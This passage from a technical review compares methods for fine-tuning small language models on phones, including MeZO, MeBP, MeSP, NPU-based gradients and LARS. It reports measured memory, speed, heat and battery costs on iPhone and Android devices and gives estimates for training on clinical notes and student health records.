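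In the November 2025 conference version, Song and Tang added a more practical task, in which the model has to turn a user's request into a correctly formed software call. Gemma 3 1B solved 11.9% of the test cases before fine-tuning, 15.1% after 100,000 MeZO steps and 33.0% after 1,000 steps with exact gradients. Training all the weights instead of an adapter gave 31.3%, so using the adapter did not reduce accuracy here.

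Multiplying the server's step counts by the phone's step times gives estimated training times for Qwen2.5 3B. Training with exact gradients takes about 5 hours (1,000 steps at 17.96 seconds each). MeZO takes about 12 days (100,000 steps at 10.28 seconds each) and still produces the worse model. MeZO would finish first only if it needed fewer than 1.75 times as many steps as training with exact gradients.

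These figures also weaken Katti and colleagues' argument that MeZO leaves room for a larger model. With block-by-block loading, that extra room almost disappears. Among the five models, it would matter only for Gemma 3 4B, which fits under a strict 1,000 MB limit with MeZO but not with MeBP.

Both durations are minimums because they do not account for throttling. Ten steps with the 3-billion-weight model take only three minutes. Song and Tang did not complete a training run on the phone, test a model trained there, or measure energy use. They used one type of phone, and their software requires Apple's A17 Pro chip or newer.

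### MeSP: a backward pass written by hand

MeBP relies on automatic differentiation to determine which values to keep while it processes a block. In *Memory-Efficient Structured Backpropagation for On-Device LLM Fine-Tuning*, Park, Hong and colleagues (2026) derived the backward pass by hand so that they could choose these values themselves. Their method, MeSP, computes the same gradients.

Its best-known step concerns the adapter. LoRA adds *BAx* to the output of a frozen matrix. The computation first produces *h* = *Ax*, which has only *r* numbers per token, and then multiplies *h* by *B*. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the gradients are:

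- for *B*: ȳ*h*ᵀ
- for *A*: (*B*ᵀȳ)*x*ᵀ

Only the first formula uses *h*. Since the second needs *x* anyway, the program can discard *h* after the forward computation and recalculate it from *x* and *A*. At rank 8, recalculating *h* takes less than 1% of the work of multiplying by the frozen matrix.

Other parts of the block offer similar savings. Many models use the activation function *x*σ(*x*), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Automatic differentiation may store both *x* and σ(*x*), but a program can calculate the derivative, σ(*x*)(1 + *x*(1 − σ(*x*))), from *x* alone. Park and colleagues worked out such formulas for attention and normalisation too. Their program also updates each block's adapter as soon as it has the gradients, then frees the memory before moving to the next block.

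On an iPhone 17 Pro, with texts of 256 tokens, MeSP reduced peak memory from 361 to 136 MB for Qwen2.5 0.5B and from 638 to 368 MB for Qwen2.5 3B. Park and colleagues report an average reduction of 49%. Each training step took 27% to 31% longer.

In the paper's comparison on the 3-billion-weight model, the hand-written backward pass achieved 89% of the total memory saving while still storing *h*, reducing memory to 399 MB. Recomputing *h*, which the paper presents as its key idea, removed only another 30 MB. Even that is hard to explain by the size of *h*, since all the *h* values in this model together take only about 1 MB at 256 tokens.

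Several of the comparisons need caution:

- The MeBP baseline is Park and colleagues' own version, which used 361 MB where Apple's used 320 MB for the same model. Measured against Apple's published figures, MeSP would still save 43% to 57%, though on a different phone.
- An appendix labels the 3-billion-weight figures at 256 tokens as interpolated, while the main results present the same numbers as measurements.
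- MeSP appears to use less memory than MeZO, but the MeZO baseline's memory grew steeply with the adapter's rank. Park and colleagues attribute this to larger random directions, which the original MeZO regenerates from a seed and does not store.
- The runs used plain gradient descent. Adam's running averages would add about 35 MB for the smallest model unless they stayed in storage.

The five-hour estimate also depends on the optimiser, because training with exact gradients can still take a long time if the settings are poor. In Park and colleagues' long test on a Mac, the loss with exact gradients rose from 3.35 to 4.31 in the first 200 steps and was still 3.33 after 1,000. It later fell to about 2.6, compared with 3.18 for MeZO. Song and Tang used Adam with weight decay and got most of their improvement within 100 steps.

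Park and colleagues also measured an average cosine of 0.001 between MeZO's estimates and the exact gradients, and they conclude that the estimates are essentially random. But the 1/√*d* rule predicts about 0.0005 for an adapter with 4.4 million weights, so the measurement confirms that MeZO is slow but doesn't show that its estimates lack direction.

Like Song and Tang, Park and colleagues timed single steps on the phone, as Geyko and colleagues point out.

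### Exact gradients on the phone's AI processor

MobiZO ran on a phone's AI processor (NPU) by giving up exact gradients. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues extended the software on two generations of Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips so that the NPU could also carry gradients back through the frozen weights. The NPU uses the same stored copy of the weights for the forward and backward passes. The adapter and the optimiser stay on the phone's main processor.

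The NPU returns 16-bit numbers, which cannot exceed 65,504, and very small gradients round to zero. Zheng and colleagues therefore multiply each row of gradients by a power of two that brings its largest value to about 4,096, then undo the scaling. If an intermediate result still reaches 60,000, the program repeats that row with a scale 256 times smaller.

MeBP and MeSP compute exact gradients, but for a model whose weights are already rounded to 4 bits. Zheng and colleagues compared the gradients of a rounded Qwen3.5 model with those of the full-precision version and found that 4-bit weights in the NPU's format made the gradients useless. Most of the error came from recurrent layers, which carry a running state from token to token, so a rounding error affects every later token. Zheng's system keeps those layers in 16 bits and the others in 8. The Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models in the iPhone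 tests have no recurrent layers, so this finding does not undermine those results, but it could affect anyone who applies the same method to a newer model.

On a public personalisation benchmark, adapters trained on the phone were nearly as accurate as adapters trained on a server GPU. Each training step was faster and used less energy than the same step on the phone's main processor.

### Few trained weights, many activations

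MeBP and MeSP save memory without training fewer weights than ordinary LoRA. Tenison and colleagues called the first version of their paper, from April 2026, *Parameter Efficiency Is Not Memory Efficiency* (2026). They compared their own adapter, LARS, with five established methods on server hardware. For Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, the averages over five sets of everyday reasoning questions were:

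| Method | Share of weights trained | Peak memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | 0.003% | 14.3 GB | 40.8% |
| IA3 | 0.01% | 19.8 GB | 71.7% |
| Prefix tuning | 0.03% | 13.5 GB | 39.2% |
| AdaLoRA | 0.45% | 16.1 GB | 75.8% |
| LoRA | 0.45% | 19.1 GB | 76.2% |
| LARS | 0.67% | 13.6 GB | 75.6% |

Prompt and prefix tuning train a few artificial tokens that precede the text, and AdaLoRA adjusts the rank of each adapter during training. IA3 learns only a set of multipliers for the activations, but to calculate the multipliers' gradients, the program has to keep the full activations for every token. LARS trains the largest share of weights and uses almost the least memory.

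LARS saves memory by dropping the separate correction for each token. It averages the vectors of all tokens, adds the vector of the last one and projects the result down to a few numbers. A small network transforms these numbers, and the adapter adds the same correction at every position. The values inside the adapter therefore take the same amount of memory however long the text is. The saving over LoRA grows from 12% of total memory at 512 tokens to 34% at 5,120.

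A single correction for the whole text suits classification better than writing. During training, the average includes words the model has yet to predict, which are not available when it writes new text. This mismatch may contribute to the lower scores on conversation summaries, which Tenison and colleagues attribute to the loss of detail about individual tokens.

A simpler change to LoRA achieves almost the same saving. LoRA-FA freezes *A* and trains only *B*, because the gradient for *A* requires the full-width input *x* while the gradient for *B* requires only the small *h*. In Tenison and colleagues' tests on questions about social situations, LoRA used 20.6 GB and reached 77.3% accuracy. LoRA-FA and LARS both used 14.5 GB and reached 77.2% and 76.7%, respectively. On yes-or-no questions, LoRA-FA used 11.0 GB and LARS 10.2 GB, and LoRA-FA was again slightly more accurate.

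On a server processor without a graphics card, LARS needed 16.9 GB at 1,024 tokens and LoRA needed 32.3 GB. IA3 needed only 19.8 GB, so the ranking of the older methods depends on the hardware and software. The paper's energy figures are less certain than its memory figures because Tenison and colleagues estimated power from the processor's load instead of metering it.

Phones need gradient checkpointing anyway, so the comparison with checkpointing matters most for them. Without checkpointing, Tenison and colleagues estimate that at 512 tokens LoRA's adapter activations take 1.39 GB and LARS's take 0.035 GB, not counting the adapters' outputs. With checkpointing, the figures are 0.13 and 0.05 GB, including the outputs. LARS's advantage shrinks to about 80 MB, while the base model's weights, stored as 32-bit numbers in this test, take 4.9 GB.

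## Complete training runs on an iPhone 17 Pro: time, heat and battery

Song and Tang timed single training steps, which end before a phone gets hot or uses much of its battery. In October 2026, Geyko and colleagues at Saarland University published the first measurements of complete runs with a model of several billion weights. They trained a 3-billion-weight model on an iPhone 17 Pro for up to seven hours at a time, using product reviews by individual people and no clinical data.

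### One person's reviews as training data

The reviews come from LaMP, a public benchmark for personalisation. In its rating task, the model reads a review and predicts the reviewer's rating of the product, from 1 to 5. Geyko and colleagues chose five users with 405 to 987 reviews each, and every past review became one training example. The prompt also contained up to four similar reviews by the same person, selected by keyword search. For one of the users, a typical example was about 530 tokens long. The program cut examples off at 1,024 tokens, which shortened 8% of them.

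The base model was SmolLM3-3B with 4-bit weights. The team merged the server-trained task adapter into it, and the phone then trained the personal adapter in three passes over one user's history. The personal adapter had rank 8 and covered two matrices in each of the model's 36 blocks.

The training program was an ordinary iOS app built on MLX, Apple's machine-learning library for its own chips. It had to stay open with the screen on, because iOS stops an app from using the graphics processor (GPU) within seconds of the app moving to the background. Nobody can use the phone for anything else during a run.

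### Memory and text length

Peak memory, in MB, depended heavily on the length of the text and on gradient checkpointing:

| Model | Checkpointing | 32 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | none | 2,328 | 2,651 | 4,655 | terminated | – |
| SmolLM3-3B | every block | 1,827 | 1,919 | 2,449 | 3,179 | 4,125 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 5,671 | terminated | – | – | – |
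| Qwen3-8B | every block | 4,712 | 4,834 | 5,560 | terminated | – |

Without checkpointing, each extra token took about 10 MB of memory, so 512 tokens would have needed more than 7 GB. iOS terminated the app during the first backward pass. Since 89% of the review examples were longer than 512 tokens, training without checkpointing was useless for this task. The 8-billion-weight model was too large even with checkpointing, because only 0.3% of the examples fit in 256 tokens.

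Dividing the 36 blocks into six groups of six, as Chen and colleagues' method suggests, was the most wasteful grouping that still ran on the phone. Geyko and colleagues found that peak memory at 1,024 tokens closely followed the formula

8.1 × 36/*K* + 282*K* + 3,610 MB,

where *K* is the number of blocks per group. Storing one block's input takes only 8.1 MB, but the activations inside a block take 282 MB. With *K* = 1 the formula gives 4.2 GB, with *K* = 6 it gives 5.4 GB, and with *K* = 9 it gives 6.2 GB, at which point iOS terminated the app. The best choice is therefore to checkpoint every block. Recomputing the activations reduced training speed by 15% to 23%. Song and Tang needed far less memory by leaving most of the weights in storage, at the price of extra loading time in every step.

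### Why the backward pass was slow

With LoRA and checkpointing, the backward pass needs about twice as many multiplications as the forward pass, but on texts of 250 tokens or more it took 3.5 to 4.2 times as long as the forward pass. The phone spent most of the extra time multiplying by the frozen 4-bit weights. The adapter accounted for only about 4% of a step, too little to explain the delay.

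In MLX, the 64 weights that share a scale all feed the same output, which suits the forward pass. To compute one output, the GPU multiplies the inputs by the integers, adds up the 64 products and applies the scale once. As a small example with groups of two, suppose an output has the integers 3 and 5 and the scale 0.1, and the inputs are 2 and 4. The output is 0.1 × (3 × 2 + 5 × 4) = 2.6. (Real groups also share an offset, which the example leaves out.)

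The backward pass reads the same matrix in the other direction. The gradient for one input collects a contribution from every output, and each output has its own scale. If a second output has the integers 2 and 4 and the scale 0.3, and the gradients of the two outputs are 1 and 2, then the gradient for the first input is

1 × 0.1 × 3 + 2 × 0.3 × 2 = 1.5.

The GPU can no longer apply one scale to the whole sum. To stay efficient, it can first multiply each output's gradient by that output's scale, which gives 0.1 and 0.6, and then reuse these two numbers for every input in the group. For the second input, this gives 0.1 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.9. This takes about as many multiplications as the forward pass, but the GPU has to read the packed integers in a different order, so it needs a separate program, or kernel.

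MLX contained a fast kernel for the backward pass, written for the parts of the GPU that specialise in matrix multiplication. No other part of MLX called it, so the backward pass ran on a slower general-purpose kernel. The fast kernel also read weights and scales from the wrong places, and it read and wrote outside the matrix when the number of rows was not a multiple of the number it processed at once. These errors went unnoticed because no test or training program used the kernel.

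Geyko and colleagues corrected both errors and made MLX use the kernel, and MLX has included the repair since version 0.32.3. The backward pass became 1.65 to 2.13 times as fast. A complete run on the 405-review history became 1.47 times as fast, taking 1.74 hours instead of 2.55, and used 26.2 kJ instead of 39.3 kJ. The loss followed almost the same course in both runs. All the other complete runs in the study used the repaired kernel.

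### Eleven runtimes

Geyko and colleagues examined the source code of eleven runtimes in August 2026 to see whether other software had the same gap. They looked for a fast GPU kernel that carries gradients through quantised weights.

| Runtime | Gradients through quantised weights |
|---|---|
| ExecuTorch | fast kernel since July 2026 |
| MLX | fast kernel, faulty and unused before the repair |
| ONNX Runtime, bitsandbytes | converts the whole matrix to ordinary numbers first |
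| llama.cpp | converts one row at a time on the main processor |
| MNN, LiteRT, TVM, Core ML | trains only with unquantised weights |
| MLC-LLM, ncnn | no training |

All eleven have fast code for the forward pass, the only direction needed to run a model. Even bitsandbytes, the reference software for QLoRA, converts the matrix in the backward pass. On the iPhone, this conversion made the backward pass 12% to 44% slower than the repaired kernel and added 1.1 to 1.5 GB to peak memory, which is very limited on a phone.

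On Android phones, training speed depends heavily on the software. Zheng and colleagues tested Fabric, a program that trains adapters on phone GPUs, with a 3-billion-weight Llama model. It processed 3.9 to 5.1 tokens per second on two recent OnePlus phones, and on one of them it lost its connection to the GPU in all four attempts. Their own software, which uses the phone's AI processor, reached 65 to 73 tokens per second on the same phones with an external cooler attached.

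### Half speed within minutes

Throttling slowed each complete run on the iPhone from about 166 tokens per second to a long-term speed of 83 to 89. Half of the slowdown came within about six minutes, and the speed had nearly levelled off after 32 to 38 minutes. The speed did not recover during the run.

The speed measured in the first minutes is therefore about twice the sustained speed. If the iPhone 15 Pro Max throttles to the same degree, 1,000 steps with Song and Tang's method would take about ten hours rather than the estimated five.

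An idle phone cools quickly. After an hour of training, it regained 95% of the lost speed within six minutes of stopping, so short breaks might seem worthwhile. Geyko and colleagues tested three schedules on a hot phone, alternating them with continuous training in blocks of 20 minutes. All three completed fewer steps per hour:

- a one-second pause after every step: 91% to 92% of the continuous rate
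- a three-second pause after every step: 78% to 79%
- ten minutes of training followed by two minutes of rest: 88% to 89%

The three-second pause cooled the phone enough to shorten a step from 5.2 to 3.6 seconds, but including the pause, each step took 6.6 seconds. Pausing was likely slower overall because a chip needs a higher voltage to run at a higher frequency, so its power rises faster than its speed. The phone's casing can shed heat only at a limited rate, and within that limit a chip does more work by running slowly all the time than by alternating between fast and idle.

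The iOS heat indicator is also a poor guide to when training can resume. It has four levels and gives no temperature. It took 26 minutes to return to normal, long after the speed had recovered.

Zheng and colleagues avoided most of the heat problem with the external cooler. Without it, sustained training of a 4-billion-weight model brought a OnePlus 15 to Android's "severe" heat level after about 18 minutes. Pausing training whenever the phone reported moderate heat kept the battery below 39 °C and yielded 27 tokens per second, 53% of the rate with the cooler. They did not compare pausing with letting the phone throttle, so their findings do not contradict the iPhone result.

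### Time and energy per token

Because the speed settles at the same level in every run, the number of training tokens largely determines how long a run takes. These are the five complete runs with the phone plugged in:

| Reviews | Training tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 405 | 0.64 million | 1.9 hours |
| 550 | 1.11 million | 3.5 hours |
| 500 | 1.16 million | 3.6 hours |
| 448 | 1.27 million | 4.1 hours |
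| 987 | 2.35 million | 7.2 hours |

The number of reviews is a worse predictor, since 448 long reviews took more time than 550 short ones. A straight line fits all five runs to within 6%:

time = 0.0112 seconds × training tokens + 13 seconds.

On battery power, training drew 4.0 to 4.2 watts and used about 0.04 joules per training token. These figures exclude the 0.26 watts the phone uses when its screen is on but it isn't training. They are approximate because the battery gauge moves in steps of 5%, or 2.8 kJ.

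The 405-review run used 47% of a full charge. The 550-review run started at 85% charge and emptied the battery at step 1,590 of 1,650. A second attempt ended at step 1,630. Only a run that started from a full charge finished, and it used 80% of the battery. With 987 reviews, a full charge lasted only 1,640 of 2,961 steps. By these measurements, one charge is enough for about 1.3 million training tokens. Plugging the phone in removes this limit but made the 405-review run 5% to 10% slower.

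Training can resume after the battery dies because the software by Zheng and colleagues saves the adapter and the optimiser's values after every update. When they deliberately interrupted runs, training resumed from the last saved point and produced exactly the same adapter as an uninterrupted run.

The energy figure does not apply to other phones and models. On a OnePlus 15, Zheng and colleagues measured 0.23 joules per token, more than five times the iPhone figure. Their model was larger, stored its weights in 8 and 16 bits, and had adapters on more matrices.

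### Which adapter settings change the cost

The size of the adapter has little effect on the cost of training, but its position in the model has a large one. Geyko and colleagues measured this on a phone that was already hot, relative to their standard adapter of rank 8 on two matrices in all 36 blocks:

| Adapter | Speed at 512 tokens | Speed at 1,024 tokens | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | – | 4,185 MB |
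| Rank 32 | −8% | −10% | 4,252 MB |
| All seven matrices per block | −26% | −17% | 4,341 MB |
| Rank 64 on all seven matrices | −35% | −19% | 5,552 MB |
| Last 24 blocks only | +34% | +45% | 4,077 MB |
| Last 18 blocks only | +67% | +77% | 4,040 MB |
| Last 6 blocks only | +171% | +243% | 3,927 MB |

Raising the adapter rank from 8 to 32 quadruples the number of trained weights but reduces training speed by at most a tenth. Adding adapters to more matrices slows training more, because each adapter adds small multiplications that leave much of the GPU idle. Putting adapters on every matrix, one of Thinking Machines' conditions for matching full fine-tuning, reduces training speed by 17% to 26% on this phone.

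Leaving adapters out of the early blocks saves the most time because the backward pass can stop at the first block that has one. Memory use hardly changes, since the base model and the stored inputs of all the blocks remain in memory.

Limiting adapters to the later blocks caused a modest loss of quality in the one task that Geyko and colleagues tested, which was choosing tags for films and ran on a server. Adapters in all 36 blocks raised accuracy from 36.1% to 48.8%, compared with 47.6% for the last 24 blocks and 47.2% for the last 18. When accuracy was averaged over users instead of questions, however, adapters in only the last 24 or 18 blocks kept just about two-thirds of the gain.

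### What the personal adapters learned

Film tagging was also the task where personal training helped most. Geyko and colleagues tested personal adapters on seven LaMP tasks on a server and repeated the film task on the phone. Each time, they started from a model that had already learned the task from other people's data.

| Task and measure | Before personal training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Film tagging, accuracy | 36.1% | 48.8% |
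| Film tagging on the phone, accuracy | 36.6% | 48.6% |
| News categories, accuracy | 80.5% | 81.1% |
| Citation choice, accuracy | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| Product ratings, average error | 0.223 | 0.205 |
| News headlines, word overlap | 0.158 | 0.159 |
| Tweet rewording, word overlap | 0.535 | 0.530 |
| Paper titles, word overlap | 0.494 | 0.486 |

A lower rating error is better. Word overlap, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how many words the model's text shares with what the person wrote. Scores on the last five tasks in the table changed little, and four of those tasks had only about one test question per user, so those four provide little evidence about individual users.

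The 12-point gain on the phone comes mostly from a few users with long histories. It is an average over all questions, and these users contribute more of them. Averaged over users instead, the gain is 2.7 points. The eight users with at least 100 records gained 17 points on average, while groups of users with fewer records gained between 0 and 4. The typical user had 36 records, which the phone trained on in three minutes.

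For users with long histories, the benefit seems to come from training on their own data. In a check on the server, training each adapter on someone else's history raised film-tagging accuracy by only 1.2 points, compared with 12.7 points for the user's own. However, the runs that lasted for hours trained rating adapters, and the study did not test their accuracy on the phone.

Training on many people's data made a larger difference than personal training. In a separate test of film tagging, the base model scored 27.8% when its prompt included four of the user's past records. With the task adapter, which is trained on many people's data, it scored 46.8% without past records and 54.7% with them. A phone cannot train the task adapter because the phone holds only one person's data. A hospital that copied the design would have to train an adapter on its own server or get one from elsewhere.

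### Equal accuracy, different answers

The phone-trained and server-trained film adapters were within one percentage point of each other in accuracy, but they gave different answers to 7.8% of the questions (about 258 of 3,302). Both used the same 4-bit base weights. The server had different kernels and more exact arithmetic, and each machine generated its own predictions, so the 7.8% reflects differences in both training and inference. Differences in inference alone can change a model's output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that next-token probabilities shift with the type of GPU and the number of texts the model processes together.

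It is unclear how much of the 7.8% comes from the phone, because some disagreement between runs is normal and two server runs were not compared. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large five times on each of 13 language tasks, changing only the random seed. On a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy varied by about a quarter of a percentage point between runs, but pairs of models disagreed on an average of 5.2% of the answers.

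An accuracy score from one model is therefore not enough to approve another for clinical use. Suppose a hospital tests a server-trained model on 1,000 patient cases and then lets phones train their own versions. At the rate in the film task, 78 of a phone's answers would differ from the server-trained model's. If accuracy stayed the same, up to 39 could go from right to wrong while an equal number went from wrong to right. The hospital would have to compare the two models case by case, and clinicians would have to judge whether the new errors are more dangerous than the old ones.

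Clinical prediction models show the same pattern on a larger scale. Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho (2026), in *Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk*, trained five models on data from about 4,400 Brazilian patients with covid-19 to predict death in hospital. The models performed almost equally well overall, but all five were right about only 66.5% of the test patients and all five were wrong about 11.5%. For the remaining 22%, the prediction depended on the choice of model. The five used different algorithms on laboratory values and vital signs, so they are likely to disagree more than two copies of one language model would.

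Software can remove some of the variation. Zheng and colleagues ran the same training job six times on two generations of Snapdragon phone, with different speed settings, and got exactly the same adapter each time. A hospital with such software could test an adapter on one phone and know that the other would produce the same one from the same data. Training on a server GPU produced a different adapter. The phone's adapter answered 103 of 175 questions from the following day correctly and the GPU's answered 108, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

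### An estimate for clinical notes

The iPhone's figures per token allow a rough estimate for clinical text. Suppose a doctor's phone holds 300 notes of 500 tokens each and trains on them in three passes:

- 300 × 500 × 3 = 450,000 training tokens
- 450,000 × 0.0112 seconds, plus 13 seconds, is about 84 minutes
- 450,000 × 0.04 joules = 18 kJ, about a third of the 55.6 kJ battery

At the rate measured on the OnePlus 15, the same job would use about 102 kJ, nearly twice what the iPhone's battery holds. The estimate also assumes that each example contains only one note. Adding four earlier notes, as the study did with reviews, would bring each example to 2,500 tokens.

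Many real notes are longer than 500 tokens. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) reports a median of 642 words per note at a US academic medical centre in 2018. In *Call me Dr Ishmael* (Patterson, Hekman and colleagues, 2024), a study of the records available to US emergency doctors, clinical text had about 1.7 tokens per word. At that rate, a 642-word note would have almost 1,100 tokens, slightly more than the phone's limit of 1,024. Training on 300 notes of 1,024 tokens each would take 2.9 hours and use 37 kJ, two-thirds of the battery.

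A medical record contains a manageable amount of text. For emergency visits in 2022, Patterson and colleagues counted a median of 359 earlier notes per visit, totaling about 98,000 tokens. Three training passes over such a record would take 55 minutes and use 12 kJ.

Long individual documents are harder to fit. The discharge letters in one of the Lausanne tests by Xu and colleagues were 1,000 to 3,000 words long, or roughly 1,700 to 5,000 tokens at the same ratio, and French text may need more. At 1,024 tokens, the phone would cut off about four-fifths of the text in the longest letters. Its memory use peaks at 4.1 GB at that length, below the iOS limit of about 6 GB, but would reach the limit at 2,048 tokens if it kept growing at the same rate. A developer could split the letters into shorter pieces, but the model would then learn to write a letter's conclusions without having seen the findings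 at its beginning.

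## A health assistant trained on 28 students' phones

Training on the iPhone 17 Pro used product reviews and film tags. *MobileFineTuner*, first posted in December 2025 and revised in 2026, describes a trial with health data from student volunteers rather than patients. For three months, 28 students wore Huawei smartwatches that recorded steps, calories, walking distance, heart rate and sleep. An app on each student's phone used these records to train a personal health assistant.

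The base model was Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights. It learns from text, so the app had to turn the watch's numbers into questions and answers. The software's developers, a team at Duke Kunshan University in China, had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 write generic templates with blanks for a student's values, trends and usual levels. The app calculated these statistics on the phone and filled in the blanks, so GPT-5.5 needed no personal records. Each student's records yielded 8,000 question-answer pairs, or nearly 90 for every day of the trial.

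In one training example, the student has averaged 11,154 steps a day over four recorded days, 43% more than in the previous period. The question is "Have I been moving enough recently?" The target answer says yes, mentions the average and the increase, and advises the student to keep a steady pace. The app trained a LoRA adapter on examples like this at night, when training was less likely to disrupt the student's phone use.

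### Fitting eight texts into 8 GB

The Duke Kunshan team wrote its software in C++ so that an Android app can include it directly. *PocketLLM* had relied on Python inside the Termux app. When the team ran the same job both ways on one phone, a training step took 489 seconds in Termux and 107 seconds in its C++ software.

The weights are not quantised. Qwen's 494 million weights take up 1.98 GB as 32-bit numbers, and each update uses eight texts, so an 8 GB phone needs other ways to save memory. The software offers gradient checkpointing and three further measures.

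One technique is to keep idle weights in storage. The program divides the weights into segments and reads each segment back when the computation reaches it. The base weights are frozen, so the program only has to write them to storage once. For Qwen, each update requires reading about 2.5 GB, which takes 0.38 seconds. Song and Tang saved much more memory with a similar approach on the iPhone, but they trained on one text at a time. With eight texts at a time, activations take up far more memory than weights.

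Splitting the batch reduces those activations. The program can process two texts at a time, add up the gradients of all four pairs, and then update the adapter. The paper states that this barely affects the result, although its final losses for Gemma 3 270M range from 3.37 to 4.28 depending on the size of the pieces. The model's perplexity (*e* raised to the average loss, so lower is better) supports this claim better. It was 29.3 with four texts at a time and 26.8 with one. A perplexity of 26.8 corresponds to a loss of 3.29, so the 4.28 probably comes from a few individual texts.

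The third measure reduces the memory needed for attention, the part of each block that relates tokens to one another. Attention normally builds a table with a row and a column for every token, and each of several parallel attention heads needs its own table. A table for 256 tokens has 65,536 entries, and one for 1,024 tokens has sixteen times as many. The software instead calculates one row at a time, which gives the same result without holding the whole table in memory. For each position, it scores all the tokens, turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1, uses them to form a weighted sum, and discards the row. The backward pass recalculates the rows it needs.

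The team measured the effect of each measure on its own:

| Measure | Qwen2.5 0.5B, peak memory | Qwen2.5 0.5B, time per step | Gemma 3 270M, peak memory | Gemma 3 270M, time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle weights in storage | −6% | +5% | −2% | +3% |
| Two texts at a time | −48% | +87% | −54% | +152% |
| Gradient checkpointing | −45% | +43% | −38% | 0% |
| Attention row by row | −16% | −8% | −10% | +9% |

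The paper attributes these figures to a Huawei Nova 9 Pro, but Qwen's peak memory use without any of the measures was 10.2 GB, more than that phone's 8 GB, so the paper may have named the wrong phone. The percentages are probably more useful than the absolute values.

In a separate test with texts of 256 tokens, the Nova 9 Pro and the Huawei P50 Pro, which also has 8 GB of memory, could not train any of four models without memory-saving measures. GPT-2 with 124 million weights needed only row-by-row attention, while GPT-2 with 355 million weights and Qwen2.5 0.5B also needed checkpointing. Gemma 3 270M did not train until all four measures were in use, but the team added them in a fixed order, so fewer might have been enough. An iQOO 15 phone with 16 GB and a MacBook Air needed none of the measures.

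### A small model with a large vocabulary

Gemma 3 270M has little more than half as many weights as Qwen2.5 0.5B, but its final layer has to score about 262,000 vocabulary entries at every position, compared with 152,000. Eight texts of 256 tokens have 2,048 positions, so in 32-bit numbers the sums are:

| Model | Weights | Vocabulary scores and their gradients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 1.1 GB | 4.3 GB | 5.4 GB |
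| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.0 GB | 2.5 GB | 4.5 GB |

Other activations add to this. Checkpointing and row-by-row attention save memory inside the blocks, but they don't reduce the memory for the scores, which are computed after the last block. Splitting the batch does, and with one text at a time, Gemma's scores and gradients take only about 0.5 GB. A developer choosing a model for a cheap phone should therefore check the model's vocabulary size as well as its number of weights.

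### Days of training on the main processor

*MobileFineTuner* uses only the phone's main processor, and the team lists support for graphics and AI processors as future work. On the iQOO 15, one of the fastest Android phones, training Gemma 3 1B on Wikipedia text took 491 hours, or more than 20 days. Runs on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, were shorter but still took about one to six days with texts of 128 tokens:

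| Model | Time | Estimated energy | Peak memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 26 hours | 76 kJ | 2.9 GB | 44.3% → 47.4% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 49 hours | 118 kJ | 4.0 GB | 24.6% → 26.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 143 hours | 438 kJ | 8.2 GB | 24.6% → 27.5% |

Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. After six days of training, the 1-billion-weight model scored slightly higher. The same training on a server reached 27.6%, so the phone did not cause the low score. On an easier set of science questions, Gemma 3 270M improved from 31.9% to 62.8% on the phone and to 63.7% on the server. The software therefore seems to train correctly but very slowly. On the Nova 9 Pro, Qwen2.5 0.5B processed about 3.5 tokens per second. The iPhone's graphics processor sustained more than 80 tokens per second with a model six times as large.

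The energy figures are estimates because the software doesn't measure the battery's output. It uses Android's power profile, a file that lists how much current each component is expected to draw. The estimated 438 kJ over 143 hours averages 0.85 watts, about a fifth of the power Geyko and colleagues measured on the iPhone.

The team's own battery tests suggest that this is too low. Continuous training of Qwen used 90% of the Nova 9 Pro's charge in 2.9 hours. Phone batteries typically hold 3,000 to 5,000 mAh, according to the paper, which is 42 to 69 kJ at the usual 3.85 volts, so the phone must have drawn between 3.6 and 6 watts. That total includes the screen and everything else running on the phone, and the test used a different phone, but these factors are unlikely to explain a difference of at least four times.

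The team acknowledges that its experiments of more than 100 hours use whole datasets to simulate the data a phone would collect over a long time. Training each night on one day's new records would take much less time. In a test with texts of 256 tokens, the iQOO 15 took about 95 seconds per update with Qwen2.5 0.5B. At that rate, one pass over 90 new pairs would need 11 or 12 updates and take under 20 minutes. The Nova 9 Pro would need about an hour, even with texts half as long.

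### Pausing to spare the battery

To keep training from draining the phone, a scheduler in the software checks the battery level after a set number of steps. If the level is below a threshold, the program pauses after each step. In one test on the Nova 9 Pro, the scheduler was set to halve the training rate when the battery fell below 60%. Below that level, the interval between steps rose from 4.9 to 9.8 minutes.

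The team then compared continuous and scheduled training on the same phone, with a threshold of 80%:

| Model | From 100% to 10%, continuous | From 100% to 10%, scheduled | Charging from 10% to 100%, continuous | Charging from 10% to 100%, scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 3.01 hours | 4.18 hours | 4.01 hours | 2.97 hours |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.86 hours | 3.80 hours | 6.41 hours | 4.86 hours |

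With Gemma, the battery lasted 39% longer and charged in 26% less time. The processor also stayed cooler during the pauses.

The Duke Kunshan team measured how long the battery lasted, not how much training the phone completed. Its results are therefore consistent with the iPhone experiments, in which every pausing schedule completed fewer steps per hour than continuous training.

A rough calculation suggests that the scheduler also reduces the training done per charge by about a fifth. Suppose it halved Gemma's training rate once the battery fell below 80%, and the battery drained evenly up to that point. The phone would then have trained at full speed for about 0.7 hours and at half speed for 3.5 hours, which equals 2.4 hours of continuous training. Without the scheduler, it trained for 3.0 hours on the same charge. The scheduler reduces the total because the phone also uses energy while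 the program sleeps.

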